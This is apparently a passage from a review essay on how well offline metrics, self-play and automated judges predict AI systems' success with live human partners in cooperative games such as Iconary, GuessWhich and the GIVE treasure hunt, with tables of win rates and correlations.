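Clark and colleagues examined 100 lost games for each of the two main models. All but 3% of TGuesser's losses involved a new word. In 35% of the losses, the drawing was fairly simple, and TGuesser guessed related words but missed the key association. Another 15% depended on what a group of icons looked like, as when a player draws a dartboard from concentric circles, and 13% depended on the exact position of the icons. Both kinds of error are unsurprising because TGuesser receives a list of icon names instead of a picture.

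TDrawer failed differently. In 32% of its lost games, it drew nothing for the new word, especially when the word was a verb. Clark and colleagues suggest that it had learned to leave some verbs out, since a drawing of "person driving a car" needs only a person and a car. In about half of its losses, it drew something relevant but not specific enough. For "hiring", it drew money, which fits buying and selling just as well.

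The human partners were rarely to blame. People had made clearly deficient drawings in 8% of the games TGuesser lost, and TDrawer had made a reasonable drawing in 6% of the games it lost. This kind of analysis can be used to identify which partner caused a failure, which a win rate cannot.

### Offline scores beside live ones

Live games need experienced players, so Clark and colleagues also proposed offline metrics. To test an AI guesser, they replay a recorded game between two people. The AI sees each drawing, along with the human guesser's attempts at the earlier drawings, and makes five guesses. It wins if it finds all the words. To test an AI drawer, they compute icon F1, the overlap between the icons in the AI's first drawing and those in a person's first drawing of the same phrase. If several people drew the phrase, the best match counts.

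The next table sets these scores beside the live win rates, both at an early point in the game and at the final cut-off.

| Model | Phrases | Offline score | Live: 5 guesses or 1 drawing | Live: 20 guesses or 4 drawings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TGuesser | in-domain | 84.3% | 83.2% | 96.0% |
| TGuesser-IND | in-domain | 85.9% | 88.0% | 97.7% |
| TGuesser | out-of-domain | 37.4% | 38.1% | 62.9% |
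| TGuesser-IND | out-of-domain | 22.7% | 23.3% | 54.0% |
| TDrawer | in-domain | 58.0 (F1) | 39.7% | 68.3% |
| Transformer drawer | in-domain | 58.2 (F1) | 45.2% | 71.9% |
| TDrawer | out-of-domain | 40.3 (F1) | 19.7% | 41.7% |
| Transformer drawer | out-of-domain | 35.8 (F1) | 12.3% | 31.0% |

In all four comparisons, including the two in-domain ones where the simpler model was ahead, the model with the higher offline score also won more live games. If offline scores were unrelated to live success, all four would have agreed with a probability of 1 in 16. But the in-domain results are weak evidence, because TGuesser lost 12 live games and TGuesser-IND lost 7, a difference that could easily be chance, and the two drawers were less than 0.2 points apart on icon F1. The out-of-domain differences are larger both offline and live.

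The offline scores were much less accurate about how often the AI would win. On out-of-domain phrases, TGuesser's win rate was 37.4% in the replay but 62.9% in live games with people. The replay also overstated the advantage of the adaptations for new words, which was 14.7 points in the replay and 8.9 in live play.

Clark and colleagues expected the replay to underestimate the AI, because the AI gets no second chance at a word once the human guesser in the record has found it. The early live results suggest, more specifically, that the replay captures little of what the AI gains when its partner revises the drawing. In all four guesser rows, the offline score is within about two points of the live win rate after five guesses. The AI made at most five guesses per drawing, so any sixth guess came after a revision. The replay therefore predicted quite well how often the AI would solve a phrase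 from the first drawing. This agreement may be partly luck, because the replay also includes later drawings when the recorded game had them.

In a recorded game, the drawer revised the drawing in response to the original human guesser's mistakes, not TGuesser's. In one live game, TGuesser guessed "shouting" and "debate" but not "moderator", so its partner added a television to the scene, and TGuesser then guessed the word. The drawer in a recorded game would have had no reason to add the television unless the human guesser had been stuck on the same word.

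Revisions also explain why the gap between the two guessers narrowed. Between the fifth and the twentieth guess, TGuesser's out-of-domain win rate rose by about 25 percentage points and TGuesser-IND's by about 31. TGuesser-IND, the weaker model, had more unsolved games after the fifth guess, and its partners could help it win many of them by revising their drawings.

Icon F1 has a different limitation, because it measures overlap with the icons a person drew rather than how often a partner guesses correctly. TDrawer's out-of-domain F1 of 40.3 happens to be close to its win rate of 41.7%, but in-domain the two are 10 points apart. Suppose a person draws "textbook" as a school bus and a book. An AI that draws only the bus has a precision of 1, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.67, yet its partner will probably guess "bus". An AI that draws a pupil, a desk and a book has an F1 of only 0.40 but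 might well succeed. Clark and colleagues give no icon F1 for one person's drawings against another's, so readers could not tell from icon F1 that TDrawer was 12 points behind an average human drawer.

The offline metrics for drawers also gave conflicting results. A drawer based on BART, another pretrained language model, had a better perplexity than TDrawer on people's drawings but a worse icon F1, both in-domain and out-of-domain. Nobody tested it with live partners, so it is unknown which metric better reflected how well the two drawers would do with them.

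Iconary supports using offline metrics to rank models, at least when the models are similar and the metric has matched live play before. Researchers need live play to measure how often people will succeed with a model, how much a better model helps them, and whether a human partner would do better.

### Why the AIs did not play each other

Clark and colleagues could also have paired TDrawer with TGuesser, which would have needed no people. They chose not to because they had found that AI players could often win with drawings that people would not understand. One likely reason is that TGuesser receives the name of each icon as text, whereas a person has to recognise the picture and guess what the drawer meant by it.

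They give no figures for this, but *Learning to Draw* (2021) gives some for a simpler game. The researchers trained two neural networks together. One used 20 lines to draw a photograph, and the other had to pick that photograph out of ten, which it did correctly every time. Six people then took the place of the second network and picked the right photograph 8.3% of the time, slightly less than the 10% expected from guessing.

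The researchers also trained a version with an added reward for drawings that resembled the photograph, as measured by a vision network. People's success rate rose to 38.3%, while the AI pair's fell to 93.3%. Choosing between the two versions by their success with an AI partner would therefore have favored the one whose drawings people couldn't read. The human sample is very small, but the 30-point difference in people's success rate is large.

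In word games too, AI players can communicate well with each other but poorly with people. In Codenames, a player gives a clue to help a teammate pick out particular words on the table. *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2024) describes early AI players, based on word vectors, that were right 100% of the time when paired with copies of themselves. Such players often gave clues that made no sense to people. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a GPT model described made-up flags, and a GPT receiver picked the right flag more often than 15 human participants did under all three sets of instructions.

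Training with more partners may help. *Drawing with Strangers* (2026) trained sketching agents in groups of up to 256 and found that larger groups led to sketches that unfamiliar agents could understand. This finding doesn't show whether people could understand the sketches.

### Later tests with people

Nobody appears to have repeated Iconary's design with a current multimodal model, meaning a general-purpose model that handles both text and images. The closest study, *Sketchtopia* (Khan and Sarvadevabhatla, 2025), used a live drawing game with specialised AI players. It recorded about 20,000 two-minute games among 916 people. The drawer sketched freehand and could give feedback with icons, and the guesser could guess while the drawer was still drawing. The website paired players at random, and each had a 15% chance of getting an AI partner without knowing it.

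The AI drawer, DrawBot, used an image generator that the researchers had adapted to players' sketches. The AI guesser, GuessBot, searched past games for a similar drawing at a similar moment and repeated what the human guesser had said. In the 800 evaluation sessions, people won 81.7% of games with GuessBot and 51.6% with DrawBot, compared with 85.5% when they played with each other. The AI was again worse at drawing than at guessing. Games with DrawBot succeeded for 74% of nouns, 56% of verbs and 30% of adjectives, which have no obvious object to draw. In the full collection of human games, those with adjectives succeeded 79% of the time.

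GuessBot's result is weak evidence about unfamiliar words, because the game has only 200 target words and GuessBot can only repeat guesses from earlier games. The fairest comparison is therefore with TGuesser in-domain. Khan and Sarvadevabhatla also showed finished sketches to two early vision-language models, CogVLM and MiniCPM. The answers were wordy and sometimes wrong, such as "gun or shoot" for a drawing of a bullet. The researchers considered such models too slow for live play. Neither result should be assumed to hold for the multimodal models of late 2026.

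Live word games with general-purpose models exist, but they are either competitive or very small. In *GameArena*'s (2024) version of Taboo, a person has five rounds to trick a language model into saying a secret word, while the model tries to guess the word and avoid saying it. The person wins when the model fails, so the win rate doesn't measure how well the two communicate.

In Dixit, a player gives a clue that should lead some, but not all, of the other players to a picture. For *Can They Dixit?* (2025), the three authors played three games against GPT-4o Mini, the weakest of the models they studied, and tended to beat it. *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) notes that the earlier controlled studies of Dixit with people were small. One consisted of a single game of 15 turns, and another analysed only 20 cards.

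Other studies use human players but remove the interaction. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had eight people guess Italian Taboo words from descriptions by Gemma 3 4B and gpt-oss-20b, two small open models. In Taboo, the describer must avoid a list of forbidden words. The participants guessed 30.8% of the target words from the models' descriptions, 85% from descriptions that other participants had written carefully, and 95% from spontaneous ones, although the human descriptions were for different cards.

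People also guessed more words when software blocked the forbidden words as the models wrote (38.1%) than when the models were only told to avoid them (23.4%). Candussio and colleagues suggest that blocking pushed the models towards more precise paraphrases. In a real game of Taboo, however, the describer could respond to wrong guesses by correcting them.

*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) used a replay much like Iconary's. In Decrypto, one player gives hints to a code that depends on four secret keywords. A teammate who knows the keywords tries to work out the code, while an opponent who doesn't know them tries to intercept it. The researchers recorded ten games by human teams, then replaced the teammate with language models and kept the human hints unchanged. The human teams had won 40% of these games, while Claude 3.7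 won 17% and GPT-4o won 3%.

As in Iconary, a replay may understate what the models could do with a live partner, who would adapt the next hint after a misunderstanding. The results still cast doubt on rankings from AI-only games. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was the strongest language model when the models played with each other, but it misunderstood human hints more often than GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-70B did.

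Many newer evaluations don't use human players. Willison (2024), in *LLM Pictionary*, describes a system by Paul Calcraft in which vision models take turns drawing and guessing. *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (2025) scores language models on self-play in games such as Taboo. *The Image Reconstruction Game* (2026) uses three language models to judge images that other models produce, and checks the judges against human ratings. These tests are easy to repeat for every new model.

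*PainterBench* (2026) provides the most recent evidence on drawing, using ratings of finished pictures to compare 14 models with people. The average AI drawing was at the 83rd percentile of the human drawings for creativity but only at the 36th for recognisability, and four models were above the human average for recognisability. This fits the earlier finding that AI players are worse at drawing than at guessing. However, the ratings don't account for revisions, which helped Iconary's drawers. TDrawer won only 19.7% of out-of-domain games with its first drawing, but more than twice as many by its fourth.

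## How closely automated metrics follow success with people

In four comparisons in Iconary, the model that scored better on the offline metrics also did better in live play, but each comparison involved only two models. Studies with more systems, or with many rated messages, can report a correlation between an automated score and a human outcome. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one falls as the other rises. A rank correlation uses only the order of the scores, which is what matters when choosing between systems.

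### Human-like descriptions and useful ones

Belz and Gatt (2008), in *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation Measures for Referring Expression Generation*, tested whether descriptions that resemble human ones are also more useful. Fifteen programs selected which properties to mention when describing a piece of furniture or a person. In two experiments with 2,250 trials each, people read the descriptions and clicked on the picture they thought each one described.

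No measure of human-likeness predicted faster or more accurate choices. The only significant correlation was that programs with better scores on NIST, a variant of BLEU, had longer reading times. The program with the highest BLEU score had the longest reading and identification times.

The result is less conclusive for accuracy than for speed. Error rates did not differ significantly between the programs, so there was little difference for a metric to predict. With only 15 programs, a correlation also has to exceed about 0.5 to be significant, so the experiments could have missed a moderate one.

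### Treasure hunts with live players

The organisers of the GIVE challenge cited Belz and Gatt's result as one reason to stop comparing output with human reference texts. Instead, they had people play a treasure hunt in a virtual 3D building. The player had to press the right buttons in the right order to open a safe and take a trophy, while a program wrote instructions in real time. Stepping on an alarmed floor tile lost the game. Some buttons did nothing and others set off the alarm, so the program had to describe the right one clearly.

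*Report on the First NLG Challenge on Generating Instructions in Virtual Environments* (Byron, Koller and colleagues, 2009) describes 1,143 games in which a central server randomly paired each visitor to a website with one of five programs. One of these, Warm-Cold, told players only whether they were getting closer to their next objective. The organisers included it to check that the method could detect an obviously poor strategy, and it did. Players found the trophy in 18% of games with Warm-Cold and 73% with the best program.

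Players in GIVE also rated the programs, so their ratings can be compared with their success. The Austin and Madrid programs tied for the best overall rating, at 4.9 out of 7, but players completed 71% of games with Madrid and only 40% with Austin. Austin's advantage was speed, as players who succeeded with it took 129 seconds on average, compared with 175 with Madrid.

Missing questionnaire answers may also have helped Austin. *Validating the web-based evaluation of NLG systems* (Koller, Striegnitz and colleagues, 2009) found that unhappy players often skipped the questionnaire, as the table shows for the easiest of the three game worlds.

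| Outcome | Games | Gave an overall rating | Average rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| success | 227 | 93% | 4.9 |
| loss | 92 | 48% | 3.4 |
| player quit | 55 | 16% | 3.3 |

The ratings received average about 4.6. If the players who skipped the question had answered like others with the same outcome, the average over all games would be 4.3. The bias is largest for programs that lose many players, which most deserve a low rating.

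Koller and colleagues also repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 91 people. Wherever both versions showed a significant difference between two programs, the same program did better in both. Another 26 differences were significant only in the internet version, and six only in the laboratory.

Ratings and success agreed more closely in the next round, from February to May 2010. *Report on the Second NLG Challenge on Generating Instructions in Virtual Environments*, by Koller, Striegnitz and colleagues, covers 1,825 games with seven programs. Players could now move freely, so instructions such as "move three steps forward" no longer worked, and success rates ranged from 3% to 47%. The rank correlation between success and the rating of overall instruction quality works out at 0.96. Ratings can apparently distinguish programs that differ this much, even if they are less reliable for closer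 comparisons, such as Austin and Madrid.

### Word overlap in chat

Chatbot researchers had no clear outcome to count, so many adopted the overlap metrics used in machine translation. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) checked these metrics against people's ratings. It used 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from support chats about Ubuntu, a computer operating system. Each conversation had five candidate replies: one picked at random from elsewhere in the data, three chosen or written by different programs, and one written by a person. Volunteers rated how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5.

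The table gives rank correlations with the volunteers' ratings. METEOR and ROUGE are other overlap metrics, and the word-vector metric compares the average meaning of the words in two replies.

| Measure | Twitter | Ubuntu |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU, up to two-word sequences | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU, up to four-word sequences | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| average word vector | 0.23 | −0.14 |
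| one half of the volunteers against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

On Ubuntu, none of the metrics correlated significantly with the volunteers' ratings. The replies ranged from random to human-written, which should have made good and bad ones easy to tell apart, and the volunteers agreed closely with each other. So neither the replies nor the volunteers are likely to explain the weak correlations.

The usual four-word version of BLEU was nearly useless here because it was close to zero for most replies. It correlated with the ratings of Twitter replies only because the software adds a small constant to avoid exact zeros, which lets shorter matches influence the score. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the recorded reply turns down a suggestion to see a film, while the program's reply accepts it. Both replies are equally sensible, but they have no words in common.

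The word-vector metrics showed statistically significant differences between programs on both datasets, and a researcher could easily have reported these as progress. But statistical significance only means that the difference in scores is unlikely to be due to chance, and people might not notice any difference between the programs.

Perplexity has a related weakness. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, point out that changing how a model picks its words can greatly change people's ratings while perplexity changes little or not at all.

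### Predicting single messages and ranking whole systems

Liu and colleagues compared scores for individual replies. A metric that is unreliable for one reply might still rank systems well, because averaging over hundreds of replies reduces random errors. A metric can also be reliable for individual replies but rank systems poorly.

Suppose three programs, A, B and C, each write directions for four routes, and a person tries to follow each set. Two metrics, X and Y, score the same directions.

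| Program | Routes completed | X for failures | X for successes | X average | Y for failures | Y for successes | Y average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 of 4 | 1, 4, 7 | 4 | 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 8 | 5 |
| B | 2 of 4 | 2, 8 | 2, 8 | 5 | 2, 2 | 6, 6 | 4 |
| C | 3 of 4 | 6 | 3, 6, 9 | 6 | 0 | 4, 4, 4 | 3 |

Across the three programs, metric X has a correlation of 1 with success. Across the 12 sets of directions, its correlation is only 0.13, because within each program X is no higher for directions that worked. Metric Y has a correlation of 0.67 across the 12 sets, because a program's successes always score 4 points more than its failures. But Y also gives lower scores for something about C's style, so it ranks the programs in reverse order of success, with a correlation of −1.

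A researcher needs a metric like X to choose a model, and one like Y for a program that writes several candidate messages and sends the best one.

Zhao, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions*, had 37 people follow written directions through buildings reconstructed from panoramic photographs, in 11,886 attempts. They reached the goal 75% of the time with directions written by people, but only 42% and 48% of the time on the same routes with directions generated by two neural networks, Speaker-Follower and EnvDrop. They did better than that, at 51% to 63%, even with human directions into which the researchers had deliberately introduced errors, for instance by swapping "left" and "right".

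Zhao and colleagues then compared several metrics with these results. SPICE, which was designed for image captions, compares the objects, properties and relations mentioned in two texts. The researchers' own compatibility model estimates how well the directions fit the route, without using a reference text. The table shows each correlation, as Kendall's tau, with a success measure that gives less credit for detours. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

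| Metric | Across nine systems | Across single sets of directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU | −0.22 to 0.00 | −0.09 to −0.05 |
| SPICE | 0.44 to 0.78 | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| compatibility model | 0.00 to 0.28 | 0.17 to 0.20 |

SPICE scores for single sets of directions vary too much to be informative, but their averages are useful for comparing whole systems. The compatibility model is better at judging single sets of directions than whole systems, though the difference is smaller. Zhao and colleagues attribute its trouble with whole systems to their variety of styles, including template-based and sabotaged directions, which differed from the model's training data. The overlap metrics BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE and CIDEr failed at both tasks.

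The evidence for SPICE is limited because the "nine systems" include each neural network twice, on different sets of routes, and three sabotaged versions of the human directions. The compatibility model isn't strong in absolute terms either. Its tau of 0.18 means it picks the better of two sets of directions about 59% of the time, ignoring ties. Three AI agents that tried to follow the directions predicted people's success about as well.

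Some automated metrics disagree with people's rankings even when scores are averaged. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017) compared average scores for three chat programs and for human replies. People rated the human replies highest, but the overlap metrics did not rank even these four in the same order as people did.

### A replay that lets the agent continue

The most encouraging result for cheaper evaluation comes from DeepMind. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, studied AI agents in the Playhouse, a simulated set of rooms full of furniture and toys. One player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions, and the other, the solver, carries them out or answers. The researchers' Standardised Test Suite works as follows:

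1. Choose a moment from a recorded game between two people, such as when the setter asks for a ball from the shelf.
2. Replay the game up to that point, making the agent repeat the human solver's actions.
3. Hand over control and let the agent act on its own for a fixed time.
4. Show a video of the result to people, who mark it as a success or a failure.

The suite had 160 such scenarios, ten in each of 16 categories. Each agent attempted every scenario ten times, and its score was the share of successes.

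Abramson and colleagues compared this score and two older proxies with live play, in which people gave the agent instructions and judged the results. One proxy was the agent's success on scripted tasks, where a program checks, for example, whether the agent has lifted the right object. The other was the log probability that the agent assigned to a human player's recorded actions, a measure related to perplexity.

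| Proxy | Rank correlation with live play | Pairs of agents in the right order (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standardised Test Suite | 0.81 | 81% |
| scripted tasks | 0.64 | 73% |
| log probability | 0.46 | 66% |

The last column converts each correlation into the percentage of agent pairs that the metric would put in the right order, if scores follow a bell curve. Guessing would get 50% right, and even the best proxy would misorder about one pair in five. Most of those errors should involve agents of similar ability.

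The differences between the proxies are also less certain than they look. The reported p-values imply that only about 19 agents were compared, which gives rough 95% confidence intervals of 0.56 to 0.92 for the test suite and 0.26 to 0.85 for the scripted tasks.

Still, there are good reasons to expect the test suite to do better than log probability or scripted tasks. Log probability gives every action equal weight, and most recorded actions consist of doing nothing, so an agent can predict them well and still miss the moment when it should grasp the ball. Scripted tasks cover only what a programmer can specify, including details such as how high an object must be to count as "lifted". They are also easy to overfit. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), agents trained on six scripted tasks did poorly when people judged them on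 scenarios taken from games with human players.

Live evaluation took about 2,200 five-minute sessions per agent, or more than 180 hours of play. The test suite needed less than a sixth of the human time, because watching a clip is quicker than inventing an instruction and waiting for the agent to carry it out.

But the test suite covers only part of a live game. The setter does nothing after the handover, so the agent can't get an answer to a question or hand over an object. Iconary's replay did continue, but with messages meant for another player. Neither method can measure how well an agent recovers from a misunderstanding with a partner's help. The correlation of 0.81 therefore applies to a game of mostly short, one-sided instructions, and there is little reason to expect the same figure for a long conversation.

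Live play was not a perfect measure either. People tended to give somewhat easier instructions to weaker agents, which would narrow the measured gap between weak and strong ones. DeepMind's best agent was too slow to play live, so its top ranking on the test suite was never checked against live play.

### An advantage in self-play, tested with people

Self-play can also serve as an automated metric if a program scores the resulting conversations. In *Towards a Proper Evaluation of Automated Conversational Systems*, Sanders, Schwartz and colleagues (2023) cite a 2019 study in which such scores correlated at above 0.7 with the ratings of people who had talked to the same six chatbots. They then tested their own self-play result on a harder task, persuading someone to donate to charity.

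The chatbot used DialoGPT, a small language model. An improved version planned ahead by considering two possible replies, simulating two three-message continuations for each, and choosing the reply with the better predicted outcome. In self-play, planning had made the conversations more positive in tone and increased the simulated user's intention to donate.

Thirty students then talked to the chatbot, half of them with planning switched on. They found the planning version friendlier and perhaps more confident, which fits the self-play result on tone. But they were less willing to use it again, and their wish to donate did not increase significantly.

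One likely reason is that planning took five to ten seconds per reply, and students rated the planning version's response speed lower. Delays don't affect a simulated user, so self-play can't measure this problem. The planning version may also have pushed harder for donations, as some comments suggest, but ratings of how pressured people felt did not differ significantly.

The study is too small to settle much. Each group had 14 people after the researchers removed one outlier from each. With 19 questions, one would expect about one significant result by chance. The researchers may have found no increase in donations because the sample was so small.

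Sanders and colleagues also point to a clearer reversal in a 2017 negotiation experiment by Lewis and colleagues. Agents trained to pursue their goals reached agreement more often than the basic agents when bargaining with other AIs, but less often when bargaining with people, because the goal-trained agents bargained harder and their human partners walked away.

### Choosing the human judgement

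A metric can only be as good as the human judgement used to check it, and there are many ways to ask people which of two chatbots is better. Smith and colleagues compared five:

- The person rates each reply of one chatbot during the conversation.
- The person rates one chatbot at the end.
- At every turn, the person sees a reply from each of two chatbots and picks one, and the conversation continues from there.
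- An onlooker reads two finished conversations between a person and a chatbot, and picks the better chatbot.
- An onlooker does the same with conversations that each chatbot had with itself.

The best format depended on how the chatbots differed. Choosing between replies at each turn worked well when one chatbot's replies fitted the conversation noticeably better, as with models trained on different data. Comparing whole conversations worked better for differences that emerge over several turns, such as a tendency to write longer replies. Rating one chatbot at a time was best for similar models that differed slightly in quality, such as a larger and a smaller version.

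The format can therefore determine whether one chatbot looks better or the two look equal. Suppose a chatbot repeats itself every few turns. In the turn-by-turn format, the person may pick the other chatbot's reply whenever this happens, so the repetition never builds up. A metric that correctly penalised repetition would then seem to match people's judgements poorly.

### Language models as judges

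A language model can judge a conversation in place of a human onlooker by answering a question about the transcript, such as whether the user's problem was solved. This is more flexible than measuring word overlap, because the model can accept a good reply that resembles no reference text. But it has only the information an onlooker would have. For example, the students in Sanders and colleagues' study had to wait for each reply, and a plain transcript wouldn't show that.

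Agreement with human onlookers is thus only a partial check. It supports using the model in place of onlookers, but using it to predict what participants experienced requires comparing its judgments with theirs. *Comparing Automatic Metrics with Human Perceptions* makes such a comparison for how human-like a chatbot seems. In a pilot study with three chatbots based on language models, an automated score did not align well with the perceptions of people who had used them. A chatbot can seem human without being useful, so the result provides little evidence about how well a model could judge success.

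How much do a judge's errors matter? Let p be an agent's true success rate, t the share of its successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of its failures that the judge wrongly passes. The judged success rate is

tp + f(1 − p).

DeepMind's human annotators were right close to 90% of the time, averaged over successes and failures. Suppose annotators mark 90% of successes (t = 0.9) and 10% of failures (f = 0.1) as successes. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time then scores 42%, and one that succeeds 50% of the time scores 50%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, but the order is correct. The better agent always scores higher on average if t and f are the same for both agents and t is larger than f.

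The order can change if the judge is more lenient with one agent. If the weaker agent writes so confidently that the judge passes 30% of its failures instead of 10%, its score rises to 54% and it overtakes the better agent. This problem is hard to see from the judge's overall accuracy, because the judge is still right 78% of the time about the weaker agent and 90% about the other. Researchers can detect this bias by comparing the judge's verdicts with participants' outcomes separately for each agent.

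## Experiments that swap an AI partner for a human one

Success in self-play or cross-play is a good reason to pair an AI with people only if that success carries over to human partners. The most direct test is to keep the task the same and replace the AI partner with a human. Chattopadhyay and colleagues did this in 2017 with GuessWhich, the game in which a person questions an AI about a secret picture. In 2026, Zeng and colleagues did the same with GPT-5.2 in the basket task, and Jones and colleagues with GPT-5 in a tangram game. The results depend partly on which role the AI plays.

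### GuessWhich

The game grew out of an earlier experiment with two AIs. Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave a photograph to an answerer and only a one-sentence caption to a questioner. After ten rounds of questions and answers, the questioner had to pick out the photograph from a pool of about 10,000. Both AIs first learned to imitate recorded human conversations through supervised learning. They then practised together through reinforcement learning, with a reward whenever an exchange brought the questioner's prediction closer to the photograph. The reinforcement learning moved the right photograph from roughly 1,000th to roughly 500th place in the questioner's ranking.

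Chattopadhyay and colleagues put a person in the questioner's place to test whether the tuned answerer was also better for people, who might use such a system to learn what is in a picture they can't see. The person read a computer-written caption, asked nine questions, and then clicked on pictures until they found the right one. The score was the mean rank, which is the average number of guesses needed.

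Each player played ten games, all with the same version of the answerer. Players completed 560 games, half with each version. They needed an average of 6.86 guesses with the supervised answerer and 7.19 with the tuned one. The difference was not significant (p = 0.44), meaning a gap at least this large would be unsurprising if the two were equally good. Players also gave the two versions similar ratings for accuracy, fluency and four other qualities.

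Each person could play at most ten games. On crowdsourcing sites, a few workers often do most of the work, and earlier research had found that people predict an AI's answers better with experience. A regular player might learn which questions the answerer could handle, and the resulting improvement would be wrongly attributed to the AI. The cap reduced this problem, but it made the size of the study depend on how many different people signed up, and the results describe newcomers rather than long-term users.

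### Which half of the AI pair had improved?

Chattopadhyay and colleagues concluded that progress with AI partners did not seem to predict progress with people. But they also tested both answerers with AI questioners, and those results suggest another explanation. The table shows the mean rank for each combination (lower is better).

| Questioner | Supervised answerer | Tuned answerer |
| --- | --- | --- |
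| person | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| supervised AI | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| tuned AI | 4.7 | 4.7 |

With an AI questioner, replacing the supervised answerer with the tuned one saved 0.3 guesses or none. Replacing the supervised questioner with the tuned one saved 0.9 or 0.6 guesses. Most of the AI pair's gain therefore seems to have come from the questioner, the half that the human players replaced. If so, the answerer had improved little, which left people little to benefit from.

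The questioner also does the guessing, so its gain may not have come from better questions. It may have asked similar questions and made better use of the caption and the answers.

In *Examining Cooperation in Visual Dialog Models*, Mironenco, Kianfar and colleagues (2017) give another reason to doubt that we can learn much about the answerer from the AI-AI score. They rebuilt the supervised pair and replaced one source of information at a time with random words. The score was the percentage of other pictures that the questioner ranked below the right one, so guessing would give about 50.

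| Replaced with random words | Score after ten rounds |
| --- | --- |
| nothing | 92.6 |
| every answer | 91.7 |
| every question | 89.6 |
| the caption | 52.5 |

The questioner did almost as well when the answers were gibberish, because it relied mainly on the caption. A much better answerer could therefore have barely changed the results of this test.

Some evidence suggests the answerer did improve. Das and colleagues found that tuning both AIs worked better than tuning only one, at least in the large pool of photographs. They also showed people the finished conversations and asked them to pick the right picture from 16. Its mean rank was 3.70 with the supervised pair's conversations and 2.73 with the tuned pair's. But the conversations differed in both questions and answers, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects.

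The human result is also too imprecise to show that the answerers were equally good. The reported error margins imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about 0.4 fewer guesses with the tuned answerer to 1.1 more. This rules out a saving of 0.9 guesses, which was the AI pair's whole gain, but not a saving of 0.3, which was the most the tuned answerer achieved with an AI questioner. GuessWhich therefore doesn't show that an improvement in the answerer failed to carry over to people.

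A clearer difference is that the AI questioners needed fewer guesses than people did. This may partly reflect how the researchers built the picture pools. They chose wrong pictures at various distances from the right one, measured in the feature space of an image-recognition network, so the right picture was in the middle of its pool. The AI questioner predicts a point in a very similar space and ranks the pictures by their distance from it. Even a vague prediction would tend to favour the picture in the middle, an advantage people didn't have. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

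### When the AI asks the questions

Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggested a follow-up with the roles reversed, so that a person answers an AI's questions. Zhou, Arnold and Yu ran such a test with three questioners in *Building Task-Oriented Visual Dialog Systems Through Alternative Optimization* (2019). One was Das and colleagues' tuned questioner. The other two guessed a picture after every answer and used that guess in forming the next question. One of these had only supervised training, and the other was also trained by reinforcement learning to choose pictures, with regular returns to training on human conversations to keep its language natural.

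The researchers measured how highly each questioner ranked the right picture among 9,628 when an AI answered its questions. Six students answered in the human games, where the questioner had five questions to find one picture out of 20. The students played first with captions from the dataset and then with captions they wrote themselves.

| Questioner | AI answerer: percentile of right picture | People, dataset captions: win rate | People, own captions: win rate |
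| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Das and colleagues' tuned version | 94.8 | 59.6% | 29.2% |
| new design, supervised | 96.1 | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| new design, tuned | 96.8 | 67.5% | 67.6% |

The questioners rank in the same order in all three columns, so testing with the AI answerer would have led a researcher to the right choice. But it gave little idea of how much the choice mattered. The best and worst questioners differed by two percentile points with the AI answerer, while their win rates differed by 8 points when the captions came from the dataset and by 38 points when the students wrote them.

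Percentiles and win rates are different scales, but this doesn't affect the contrast between the last two columns. Dataset captions resembled those the questioners had trained on and often contained most of the information they needed. The students' captions were probably less familiar to the questioners, which would make the conversation more important. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only six students.

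An offline metric, perplexity on recorded human questions, gave some warning about the weakest questioner, which scored 545, compared with 61 and 55 for the other two. Reinforcement learning had rewarded it for helping the AI pair succeed, whether or not its questions still resembled a person's.

*Dialog without Dialog Data* (2020) found that this kind of drift can reverse a ranking. The researchers trained a questioner first on single questions about pictures and then on whole guessing games. In one version, they froze the part that puts questions into words. In another, they let the wording change along with everything else, and some questions became gibberish, much like the private codes in a signalling game.

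The frozen version did better than the drifting one in five of six test settings with an AI answerer. In the sixth, which had nine everyday photographs and nine rounds, the drifting version found the right picture 78% of the time and the frozen one 53%. With people answering, the frozen version was right in 69% of games, the drifting one in 45%, and a questioner without any training on whole games in 23%. If the researchers ran only one batch, the percentages imply fewer than 50 games per version. The human games also had only four questions, so they don't exactly match any of the AI tests. Still, a researcher who had used only the sixth setting would probably have picked the questioner that did worse with people.

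Unlike GuessWhich, these studies found large differences between AIs when people were their partners. This may be because an AI that asks questions has more ways to confuse a person than one that answers them. Most questions people asked in GuessWhich called for a yes or no, which even an AI with poor language can give. A questioner has to ask something a person can answer, and then it has to interpret the reply.

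### Baskets in all four combinations

Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 as both director and matcher, with people and with itself. They analysed 89 pairs over four rounds:

- 32 pairs of people
- 22 pairs with a human director and an AI matcher
- 17 pairs with an AI director and a human matcher
- 18 pairs of GPT-5.2 copies.

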